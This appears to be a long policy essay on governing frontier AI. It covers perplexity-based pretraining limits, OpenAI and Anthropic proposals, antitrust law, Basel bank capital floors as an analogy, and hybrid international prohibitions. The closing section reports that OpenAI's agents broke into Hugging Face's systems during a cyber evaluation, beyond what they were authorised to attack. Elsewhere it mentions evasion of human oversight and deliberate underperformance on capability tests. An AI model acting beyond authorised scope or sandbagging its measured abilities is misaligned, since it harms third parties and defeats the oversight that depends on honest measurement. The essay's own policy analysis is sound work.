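
Developers split text into tokens differently, so perplexities from different laboratories are not directly comparable. If another company's software splits the same four words into six tokens, and its model also gives the whole text a probability of 1/128, the calculation uses the sixth root and the perplexity is about 2.2 instead of 3.4. The two models predict the text equally well, but only the first would exceed a limit of 3.

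Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that laboratories might report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the number of bits needed to encode the text by the text's length in bytes, so the result doesn't depend on the number of tokens. A probability of 1/128 corresponds to 7 bits, so if the four words take up 28 bytes, both models score 0.25.

The result would also depend on the text used for the test. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, and Pachocki warns that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. A laboratory that trains mainly on software would reach a limit measured on code sooner than an equally capable laboratory that trains mainly on scientific papers. A company close to a limit would also want its model to look worse than it is, and could pick a text that the model happens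 to predict badly. This is the reverse of the forecaster's usual worry that companies will inflate their test scores. An outside body would therefore have to choose the text and run the test.

**Abilities gained after pretraining.** Developers improve a finished base model by other methods, such as training it to reason step by step. Pachocki concedes that this reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from training after the base model was finished, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Unless a change of tokenizer distorted the comparison, a perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress that followed.

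A company that had to stop pretraining at a certain score would also have a strong incentive to shift its spending to later stages of training. The unnamed "other measurements" would have to detect this, and the limits would probably have to rely on them more than on perplexity.

A limit on perplexity cannot distinguish between models that differ in specific dangers, because perplexity is an average over a whole text. A developer could remove virology papers from its training data and make its model much less useful to somebody building a biological weapon, while its score on a body of code barely changed. Another developer could add laboratory protocols and make its model much more useful for that purpose, with an equally small change in the score. Google DeepMind researchers also point out that a good score does not prove that a model's answers are accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI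 Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. States that banned substantial help with biological weapons would still need thresholds based on uplift.

Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score can never reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger jumps in intelligence as models approach that minimum. If he is right, spacing later limits evenly would allow a bigger jump at each step than at the one before.

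### How governments dropped out

OpenAI had earlier proposed a much larger role for governments. In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki wanted company frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capabilities. He wanted governments to develop common ways to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, and to decide when development should slow or stop. OpenAI would also work on voluntary standards with other laboratories, but these would "complement—not replace" federal law. His position had changed considerably since his letter to California a year before, in which he proposed that signing another framework should be enough to comply.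 He now wrote that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules, and proposed democratic standards and independent checks as the remedy.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed independent evaluators with the same sort of access as employees, coordination between governments and industry, and international cooperation on safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. He argued that progress should slow enough for safety to keep up, but he did not propose stopping it.

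On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it relies on self-regulation, with four layers of oversight. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check that these arrangements for supervising a company exist, but none of them prohibits an outcome, and no court can enforce the accord.

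Altman later presented the November proposal as a way to carry out the accord, in which he said the laboratories had agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. By then OpenAI was asking for an *industry* standard. Pachocki's essay of 22 November describes no role for governments. Altman and Brockman wrote that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not suggest who would ask the question or how an answer would bind a company.

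Amodei went the other way. On 30 November, a few hours before Altman and Brockman's post, he published a second part of his essay with five principles for federal legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block a dangerous one.
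- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quoted him.

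Gupta writes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that federal rules would be a minimum that individual states could exceed. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. This differs sharply from Anthropic's decision in February to give up its own pledge to pause, but it is consistent with the reason for that decision, since a law would stop Anthropic's American rivals too.

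Together, these texts do not amount to a hybrid design. OpenAI's November proposal is an industry limit without a floor of prohibitions agreed by states. The September papers would involve governments, but mainly in setting or enforcing the thresholds. The accord has a government's signature but contains no prohibition. Amodei's plan includes the strongest public powers of the group, but it covers only one country.

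OpenAI comes close to naming a forbidden outcome. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future, and they asked every frontier laboratory to promise the same. Ministers at Seoul had already named evasion of human oversight as a severe risk. If states turned that concern into a prohibition, shared limits and a monitoring milestone could be one way for developers to comply. For now, the commitment is only a company's pledge, and OpenAI decides what counts as giving up control.

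Some American legislators want to write the prohibition themselves. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar wants to outlaw "AI too powerful for humans to control". Safety experts quoted there thought Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. The bill's supporters offer it as an alternative to pacing, but they would face the same measurement problem as OpenAI, since a regulator would need a way to tell when a model had become too powerful.

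### What other laboratories said

Microsoft gave the most useful reply. Suleyman published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. He called that access a special case. Other developers would need a common text that none of them controls.

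Anthropic has said that it prefers tests of capabilities, but thezvi complains that it did not name a specific alternative measure. Anthropic may have a legal reason for not publishing its own scores. It sold shares to the public in November, and companies that do this restrict what they publish for some weeks afterwards, in its case until 14 December. A new technical figure could also prompt investors to ask why it was missing from the documents for the share sale. Shared limits depend on developers sharing their figures, so securities law may be a minor obstacle.

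Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around. thezvi thinks publication is worthwhile even before the scores are comparable, since outsiders could follow each company's progress. That seems right, and publishing needs no agreement between companies. But publishing a score is much easier than stopping at a set score, and none of these replies includes a promise to stop. It was also easy for Microsoft to support the proposal, because a model at 0.819 is far from any limit that would constrain OpenAI's best models.

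### Would the pact be legal?

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. A promise by the leading developers not to build better models until a certain date or milestone looks like such an agreement, and good intentions may not make it lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous work.

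Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before acting, as Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported. He was talking about giving the public confidence in each laboratory's work, through measures such as independent auditors and written safety cases before large training runs. A company can take those measures alone, so his remark does not settle whether several companies may agree on a ceiling, as OpenAI proposed in November.

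A common ceiling would stop the leading developer first and let the others catch up, so it would not simply protect whoever is ahead. Once the largest companies had all reached it, however, they could stop competing on capability and save a great deal of money, and they would share control over when to start again. Critics of Amodei's September essay worried similarly that tighter rules might restrict competition and give established companies more influence over standards, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed, but it has not explained how outsiders would take part in setting the limits.

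A law would deal with much of this. If Congress imposed the ceiling, each company would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement with its rivals, and officials would answer to voters for the level they set. This is a practical argument for governments to write the minimum rules, separate from the question of who has the better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A few companies in one country

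OpenAI argues for common limits because caution puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. Shared limits would reduce that disadvantage, but only if nearly all developers keep to them. Amodei, who welcomed the White House accord, warned that one company withdrawing from the voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, InfoCom reported. He concluded that only a law can get developers generally to comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

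The record since his first essay supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace, as The Washington Post observed in a report cited by The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Anthropic has since postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

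Amodei called the six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Such short leads could also undermine a pact. If American companies stopped at a limit and took eighteen months to build a better monitor, a Chinese developer that had started a year behind could pass the limit while they were still waiting. The American companies would then have to break the pact or let a less restricted rival take the lead. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also raised the possibility that developers of open-weight models might not accept the proposed cap.

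Amodei wants the United States to lengthen its lead over China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and protecting model weights from theft. This would give American companies more time to be careful. It might work for a while, but it would also give China less reason to accept a limit written by the companies that benefit from those restrictions, even though the two governments have started a dialogue on AI.

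In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed a more international plan. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that developers might agree to cap annual growth in capability, and that the world would eventually need an inspection authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2026, Altman still considered international coordination the clearest case in which OpenAI would need government help, Free Press Journal reported. Neither of the November texts includes a request for this help.

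## Bank capital rules: an international minimum under firms' own risk models

Banking regulators have worked on a version of this problem for more than twenty years. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, sets international minimum standards for how much capital banks must have. Since the mid-2000s it has let banks estimate much of the risk that determines the amount. The Committee found that honest banks can apply the same rule and get different answers.

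Capital is the money a bank has from its owners, rather than from depositors and other lenders, and it absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. The Committee's 1988 accord required a bank to have capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, which the bank calculated by multiplying each loan by a percentage called a risk weight. A loan of €1 million with a weight of 100% required €80,000 of capital, and one with a weight of 50% required €40,000. The accords are standards rather than treaties. Committee members agree on them and propose them for adoption at home, where national authorities may set stricter rules.

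### What Basel II left to the banks

The 1988 weights covered broad classes of loan, so they took little account of differences between borrowers. The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) kept the 8% minimum but gave banks a choice of how to calculate the weights.

Under the standardised approach, the weight depends largely on the borrower's credit rating from an outside agency. In the detailed rules, the Basel Committee's *Part 2*, a loan to a company has a weight of 20% if the company has one of the best ratings and 150% if it has one of the worst. The alternative, the internal ratings-based approach, is open only to banks that have their supervisor's explicit approval. It uses three main quantities:

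- the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower fails to repay
- the loss given default, which is the share of the loan that the bank would then lose
- the exposure at default, which is the amount the borrower would owe at that point.

A loan's expected loss is the probability that the borrower defaults, multiplied by the amount owed at default and the share of it the bank would lose. If a borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting on €1 million and the bank would lose half of it, the expected loss is €5,000. Capital has to cover losses well beyond the expected ones, so the bank puts its estimates into a formula that produces the risk weight. The Basel Committee wrote the formulas, and banks that use this internal ratings-based (IRB) approach may not substitute their own. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) distinguishes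 two versions of the approach. In the simpler one, banks estimate only the probability of default, and supervisors' rules set the other two quantities. In the advanced one, banks estimate all three.

The Basel Committee had given its reasons in a consultation paper, *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001). It wanted capital requirements to follow risk more closely and to reward banks for getting better at measuring risk. Many banks had recently made considerable progress with this. But the Committee's surveys also showed that many, including some of the best, struggled to estimate some quantities reliably and in a way that a supervisor could check, so it offered the simpler version. It also refused to let banks calculate their requirements with models of their whole loan book, because it doubted that the data were good enough and that anyone could validate the results.

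To use their own estimates, banks needed at least five years of data for the probability of default, and at least seven for the loss on loans to companies, governments and other banks. A bank with limited data on its own defaults had to add a larger margin of caution. The 2001 paper proposed that a bank using this approach for some of its loans should extend it to all its significant business, since it could otherwise pick whichever method gave the lower capital requirement for each type of loan.

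Even so, banks had an incentive to underestimate risk as well as to measure it better. The Committee wanted total capital in the banking system to stay about the same while giving banks a reason to move to the advanced methods, so a bank could lower its requirement by doing either. The requirement is proportional to the estimated loss given default, so a bank that cuts this estimate from 50% to 25% halves the capital it needs for the loan.

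In the early years, the Committee provided some protection against this by setting temporary minimums, which fell from 95% to 80% of the capital a bank would have needed under the 1988 rules.

### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

By 2013, outsiders had published many studies of banks' risk weights, and several had found large differences. *Model behaviour*, an opinion piece in Business Standard, claimed that investors increasingly believed banks "massage their sums" to reduce their capital requirements. A low average weight does not by itself show that a bank has done this, because a bank that lends only to safe borrowers should have one.

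The Basel Committee tried to separate the two explanations in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). It gave 32 large international banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of borrowers, made up of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank estimated the probability of default for every listed borrower to which it had exposure. Banks on the advanced approach also estimated the loss given default, in most cases for a standard type of unsecured loan. Since the borrowers were the same, any differences in the estimates had to come almost entirely from the practices of banks and their regulators.

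The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky each one was. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. If one bank expects to lose 20% of a loan when the borrower defaults and another expects to lose 50%, the second needs two and a half times as much capital for the same loan, even if they agree on the chance of default.

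To show the effect on a whole bank, the Committee assumed that each bank reported capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets, then recalculated the ratio using the median risk weights for its loans to governments, banks and companies. The largest fall was 2.2 points, to 7.8%, which is below the 8% minimum, and the largest rise was 1.8 points. The ratio changed by less than one point for 22 of the 32 banks.

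This only partly supports the investors' suspicion. Of the ten banks that moved by more than a point, only two had been more lenient than the median, and eight had been more cautious. When supervisors visited 12 of the banks, they found many differences in data and modelling choices. Some banks had applied estimates based on medium-sized companies to very large ones, and others had filled gaps in their data with expert judgement.

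Regulators also caused some of the variation. About half the countries let banks wait more than 90 days, up to a maximum of 180, before counting certain late borrowers, such as households, as in default.

A separate analysis covered the loans that more than 100 banks actually held. In a subset of 67 banks, average risk weights ranged from 11% to 62%, so one bank needed €0.88 of capital for every €100 of exposure and another needed €4.96. The Committee roughly estimated that up to three-quarters of the variation in credit risk weights came from real differences in what the banks held, and attributed the rest to differences in practice. It admitted that nobody knows the "true" level of risk, and that two banks could report identical figures that are both wrong. Comparing firms with one another therefore can't show which of them is right.

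### The output floor

The Committee considered several remedies in 2013, including fuller disclosure, clearer guidance and limits on banks' estimates. It also considered publishing benchmark estimates, but worried that banks would treat these as a safe harbour and that capital requirements might gradually fall as a result. Merging AI companies' thresholds into a common standard could carry the same risk, since a company with a stricter threshold might relax it to match.

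In December 2017 the Committee's oversight body agreed on an output floor. This is a lower limit on the result of a bank's calculation, and unlike a floor of prohibitions it does not forbid any outcome. Banks with approval can still use their own estimates under the Basel Committee's *Internal ratings-based approach for credit risk* (2017), though in some cases they must use a supervisor's value. But they also have to run the standardised calculation, and their risk-weighted assets cannot count as less than 72.5% of the standardised result:

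risk-weighted assets that count = the larger of (the bank's own result) and (0.725 × the standardised result).

The table shows three invented banks for which the standardised calculation gives 100. Capital is 8% of the amount that counts.

| Bank's own result | Amount that counts | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 60 | 72.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
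| 50 | 72.5 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The floor does not change the first bank's requirement. The third bank needs 45% more capital than its own model implies, but still less than the 8 it would need under the standardised approach alone. A bank can therefore reduce its requirement by at most 27.5% by using its own model, and a more optimistic model would not reduce it further.

Banks object that the floor penalises banks whose models are accurate. If the second and third banks have both measured their risk correctly, the third is safer but needs the same capital. It could replace some of its loans with riskier ones in the same standardised category, and its requirement wouldn't rise until its own result passed 72.5. For banks like these, the floor weakens the link between risk and capital that Basel II was meant to create.

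This is a real drawback, but the objection assumes that somebody can tell which models are accurate, and in 2013 the Committee could not. The floor insures against errors in the models. Banks with good models hold extra capital because of it, and it is most useful when a model is badly wrong. The 72.5% figure came from negotiation. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* called the floor perhaps the most contentious part of the reforms and reported that disagreement over its level had delayed them by a year.

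Countries have been slow to apply it. The original plan was to start in January 2022 and phase in the reforms over five years, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel III Finally Finalized* (2017). The Basel Committee (2025) reported in October 2025 that the output floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions, though not all of them had reached 72.5%. The European Union, for example, began in January 2025 with a floor of 50%. At that level, the third bank in the table would not have needed any extra capital. The United Kingdom had postponed its start to January 2027, and the United States had not adopted final rules when the Committee reported. A standard can spread widely without a treaty, but two of the world's largest financial centres had still not applied this one almost eight years after the agreement.

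### How much of this could apply to AI

An output floor needs a common calculation that every firm runs alongside its own. AI has no such calculation. A rough equivalent would be a reference risk model, written by governments or a technical body, with fixed tests and fixed assumptions about attackers.

Suppose states allow an AI system to add at most 0.01 catastrophic attacks a year. A developer's own risk model gives 0.005 for its new system, and the reference model gives 0.02. With a floor of 72.5% of the reference model's figure, the developer would have to count 0.0145. It could not release the system without better safeguards, even though its own estimate was half the limit. The percentage is borrowed from banking and has no particular justification for AI, but any percentage would limit how much a developer could gain from convenient assumptions.

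The weak point in applying this approach to AI is the lack of data. Banks see borrowers default all the time, so they and their supervisors can compare many of their estimates with what happened later. But governments rarely default, and banks disagreed most about them. The Basel Committee found that the spread of banks' risk weights around the median was 110% for governments, 43% for banks and 22% for companies. Part of that gap arises because the estimates for governments are so low that small differences look large in percentage terms, but scarce data probably contributed too. There is no record at all of catastrophes caused by AI. A reference model for AI could make developers' answers more consistent, but nobody could show that it made them more accurate. If its assumptions were too optimistic, the floor would be too low for everyone.

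Capital also differs from a safeguard in that it absorbs losses rather than preventing them. A bank may take almost any risk if it has enough capital, and if it falls slightly short it can raise more or lend less. An AI developer has no reserve that could make up for an engineered pandemic. The bank rules are therefore a better guide to controlling firms' estimates than to deciding which outcomes to forbid.

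The simpler version of the internal approach may be easier to copy than the output floor. The Committee considered each quantity in the calculation separately and let banks estimate only those they could estimate well. For most unsecured loans, the 2001 paper proposed that banks without their own approved estimates should assume a loss of 50%. Governments could divide an AI risk model similarly. They could supply the number of likely attackers, set a deliberately cautious value for anything nobody can measure, and let developers estimate what they can test. A developer could replace a cautious value with its own estimate once it had convinced a regulator that its evidence was good enough.

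That would give regulators a power they lack in the EU and California, where AI developers do not need approval for their thresholds. Regulators could use this power without decades of loss data, because they could refuse any risk model that its developer couldn't justify.

Someone would also have to keep the common calculation up to date. Basel II's temporary minimums were calculated from the 1988 rules, and the Committee recognised from the start that this would become impractical. By 2013 several countries had dropped the minimums, while others set them at levels between 80% and 100% and calculated them in different ways. A reference test for AI would become obsolete much faster than a table of loan weights, and the Committee took more than four years to agree a remedy after its comparison of banks.

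## Does the combination cure the weaknesses of each approach alone?

Bank supervisors can reject a bank's risk model before the bank uses it, and they work under a minimum standard that many countries share. No arrangement for AI has both features. The table compares the main cases, with bank capital rules in the last row.

| Case | Who writes the floor | What it names | Can safeguards satisfy it? | Who sets and approves thresholds | Who checks | After a breach | Reach |
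|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | nobody; ministers planned to look for thresholds | severe risks, with two examples of capabilities | yes | companies set; nobody approves | no assigned body | a promise to stop, without a penalty | 20 companies |
| Beijing lines | scientists, as a proposal to states | a mix of abilities and behaviours | not where a line bans an ability | left open | international audits | countries with weak rules lose market access | worldwide, if adopted |
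| Segerie's plan for the Global Call | states, by merging company limits | thresholds for unacceptable risk | depends on the merged wording | companies at first, then a technical body | an international body | left to negotiators | worldwide, if adopted |
| EU rules for frontier models | no floor; experts name four risks | dangers to assess, none of them a forbidden outcome | yes | developers set; no prior approval | AI Office and outside evaluators | fines, restriction or recall | 27 countries and anyone who sells there |
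| California SB 53 | no floor; legislators define a catastrophe | an outcome, defined but not forbidden | yes | developers set; nobody approves | attorney general, afterwards | up to $1 million for breaking the framework | developers active in the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | no floor; legislators define a catastrophe | an outcome, defined but not forbidden | yes | developers set; nobody approves | yearly auditor from 2028 | up to $3 million | developers active in the state |
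| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | legislators | a forbidden outcome: unreasonable risk of critical harm | yes | developers set; no prior approval | attorney general and courts | court order, up to $30 million | one state; legislators later removed the ban |
| OpenAI's November proposal | nobody | no outcome | better monitoring lifts the limit | developers jointly; nobody approves | undecided | undecided | companies that join |
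| Bank capital rules | Basel Committee, for countries to adopt | a minimum amount of capital | capital satisfies it | banks estimate; supervisors approve | national supervisors | the bank raises capital or lends less | 27 jurisdictions, unevenly |

Among the laws on frontier models, only the first version of New York's forbade a catastrophic outcome and let developers choose the thresholds. Banking regulation has the approval and the reach that a complete hybrid would also need, but it doesn't forbid any outcome, so the hybrid would have to borrow from both.

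### What happens to each weakness

Critics say that agreements between states are slow, vague, soon out of date and hard to verify, and that company policies are self-interested, inconsistent, easy to revise and unenforced. Of these eight weaknesses, the hybrid design largely removes only the tendency of agreements to go out of date.

If states wrote only prohibited outcomes into their agreement, they could leave it unchanged while developers changed the tests. Governments will presumably object to an AI-assisted biological weapon in 2036 as much as they do now, whereas a limit on training compute may mean little by then. This approach would also avoid the problem with the Beijing line on cyber attacks, which banned an ability rather than an outcome. Two and a half years later, OpenAI released a model that very probably had that ability.

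The gain in speed is smaller. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express, reports that a UN group of governmental experts on cyber security first met in 2004 and produced 11 norms of state behaviour in 2015, including that states should not attack critical infrastructure. A hybrid design needs this kind of short, non-technical list, but this one took eleven years and is still voluntary. Leaving out the technical detail removes one cause of delay, but conflicting interests can also slow governments down.

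A hybrid design leaves developers, rather than diplomats, to settle what vague terms mean. Each developer decides for its own models how much help with a weapon is "substantial". In the earlier invented example, two developers set very different limits from the same numerical floor. If the floor were only a word like "substantial", their limits could differ even more.

Company-set thresholds make verification harder. Instead of learning one uniform limit, an inspector must learn each company's threshold and judge whether it would prevent the forbidden outcome. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews of whether a company follows its own framework, which is often unclear, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning them. Such reviews are worth having, but like the Illinois audits, they don't assess the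 thresholds themselves. Reviewing whether a framework is adequate is a separate and harder task.

An agreed list of prohibitions would make developers' policies more consistent by closing gaps in coverage. If states had prohibited autonomous cyber attacks, Anthropic would have needed a cyber threshold in February 2026, when its public policy had none. But one company's cyber threshold could still be stricter than another's.

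Letting developers revise thresholds keeps the rules up to date but also allows developers to weaken them, which is awkward for the design's supporters. A company that can tighten a threshold within a week of discovering a new danger can also loosen one in the week before a launch. States could let companies tighten thresholds at once but require permission to loosen them. None of the AI cases in the table includes such a rule.

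Self-interest also remains a problem, because the developer still profits from the release and, under a hybrid design, also interprets the prohibition. Enforcement falls to national governments, which would have to pass laws with penalties. New York's legislature passed such a law, then removed the prohibition that the penalties were meant to enforce.

### The case for agreeing only on ends

The strongest argument for the hybrid design is that governments with very different ideas about regulation can still want to avoid the same disasters. They can agree on prohibitions without agreeing on a test protocol or waiting until a good one exists. When the science improves, developers can change the tests without every parliament having to ratify a new text.

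International protection of the ozone layer began in a similar way. In the Korea Times article *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect points out that the Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. It provided common definitions and a forum for comparing data. Seven weeks later, researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and two years after that, governments agreed on the binding Montreal Protocol.

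The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent for agreeing on the aim first. But governments set its limits themselves rather than leaving them to chemical companies, so it supports only half of the hybrid design. The case for letting developers set the thresholds still needs a reason to trust them.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, provide one. They recommend that governments begin with broad requirements, such as keeping risks from frontier systems at an acceptable level, and make them more specific as good practices emerge. Meanwhile, regulators and outside parties would closely supervise how developers comply. The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

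- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

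The fourth assumption is a reason for close supervision, but Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether it favours broad principles or detailed rules. A company with the wrong incentives may interpret a principle in its own favour, or obey a detailed rule to the letter while defeating its purpose.

The sixth matters most for the hybrid design. It seems right about many safeguards, since an official who couldn't design a filter can still hire people to try to break it. It is less convincing about risk thresholds, because a regulator who doesn't know how many people want to carry out a biological attack cannot easily judge a developer's guess. If neither side can estimate a quantity well, nobody can supervise how the developer uses its freedom to set the estimate.

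Agreeing on which outcomes to prohibit also helps less when the danger is a process. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 24 September 2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Developers already use AI in their research, so governments would have to specify how much is too much, and the hybrid design was supposed to keep that kind of technical detail out of the agreement.

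### What could make things worse

A weak agreement might be worse than none, because it would give official approval to lenient thresholds. Today a critic can say that a company wrote its own rules. Under the agreement, the company could reply that its rules comply with an international standard, and a government could cite the same standard as a reason not to pass a stricter law.

Something similar could happen under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a US federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that several of its provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI does not define. The framework would also override state laws. Congress could override them quickly, but the methods for measuring the risks might take years to develop, so the state rules could disappear before the federal ones could work.

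Legislators also cannot assume that a definition will soon follow. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. If an international floor left "substantially" undefined, the term could stay undefined for longer, since no single legislature or court would be responsible for settling it.

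A related fear is that developers will do only the minimum. According to a sponsor of New York's law, some in the AI industry soon treated California's as a ceiling, and a company that does more than the minimum takes on a burden that its rivals avoid. Whether a minimum would lower standards depends on how they would change without one. Miailhe writes that companies "move the goalposts" as the race intensifies, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. If standards are already slipping, a minimum that is not set too low is more likely to stop the decline than to cause it.

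The rules would not bind developers in countries that stay out. The Indian Express article notes that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, beyond the reach of any regime that covers only Western developers. Importing countries could make compliance a condition of sale, but that would do little to control weights that anyone can download.

According to figures in The Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%. A list of prohibitions that only those two accepted would therefore cover about 90% of capacity, compared with about 10% if every country except them accepted it. Twenty-two leaders endorsed the September call for control of frontier AI, but neither the United States nor China signed it. The number of signatures is a poor measure of progress unless these two countries are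 included.

The agreed prohibitions would bind governments' own AI programmes only if states chose to include themselves. At a summit in Spain, neither the United States nor China would sign even a non-binding pledge on military AI, Asia Financial reported in *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*.

### When delegation to firms works

Governments have let companies write rules before, and scholars have studied the conditions for doing so. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) proposed that each company write its own rules and submit them to the government, and that breaking them be an offence once the government ratified them. The company's own compliance group would watch for violations, and its director would have to tell the authorities if managers ignored its findings.

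California has adopted only the second half of this idea, because SB 53 enforces companies' frameworks without requiring an official to ratify them. The law therefore omits the step at which someone outside the company could say that its rules are too weak. Braithwaite's article discusses partial versions of the model in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals. It also has sections on the model's weaknesses and on finding the right mix of regulatory strategies, so it doesn't support relying on delegation alone.

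A related approach, management-based regulation, legally requires a company to identify its risks, plan how to control them, carry out the plan and keep records, but lets the company choose the controls. It suits industries in which firms differ too much for one detailed rule. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is such an industry because its uses and dangers are varied and change fast.

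Proponents cite evidence that requiring companies to write their own safety plans can work. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after regulators required food producers to plan for safety. These cases are relevant, but the harm in both could be measured regularly, so a regulator who saw illness rise could tell that the plans were failing. Regulators can't test plans for preventing AI-assisted pandemics this way, because none has occurred and waiting for one would be unacceptable. The evidence is therefore more useful for judging whether to delegate the control of frequent harms, such as fraud, than the control of catastrophes.

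Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may "go through the motions" and produce the required plans without changing what they do. They want outside auditors and continued monitoring by regulators. They are sceptical of fixed prohibitions as the main way to govern AI, since a regulator would have to know in advance which actions and outcomes to specify. But they accept targeted rules alongside management plans where a danger is well understood, so their approach is compatible with a short list of forbidden outcomes, though not a long one.

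Schuett and colleagues recommend that AI regulation begin with broad principles and move towards specific rules. Nuclear regulation in the United States moved the other way. It began with specific rules and shifted towards broader principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. However, nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the American military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing less than developers, which makes early delegation more necessary but also more dangerous.

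There are so few frontier AI developers that a government could afford to supervise each of them closely, a condition that is harder to meet in banking or food. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in the developers' offices. This is practical with five or ten laboratories, though it would be impractical with thousands of food producers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face as a test

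Suppose states had already agreed to prohibit harmful autonomous cyber attacks when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. Whether the break-in would have breached the prohibition depends mainly on the meaning of "harmful" and "autonomous".

The first is "harmful". If unauthorised entry into another company's systems counts as harm, OpenAI's agents crossed the line. If the floor required serious financial loss, as the Beijing line does, someone would have had to estimate the damage. If it used California's definition of a catastrophe, the most precise available, it would almost certainly not have covered the break-in, one of the clearest warnings so far, because that definition requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

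The other is "autonomous". OpenAI could say that people had authorised the agents to attack systems, since that is the purpose of a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face could answer that nobody had authorised them to attack its systems. Drafters could settle this by requiring permission from the owner of the system under attack. Without this small change, a developer could defend almost any accident during testing.

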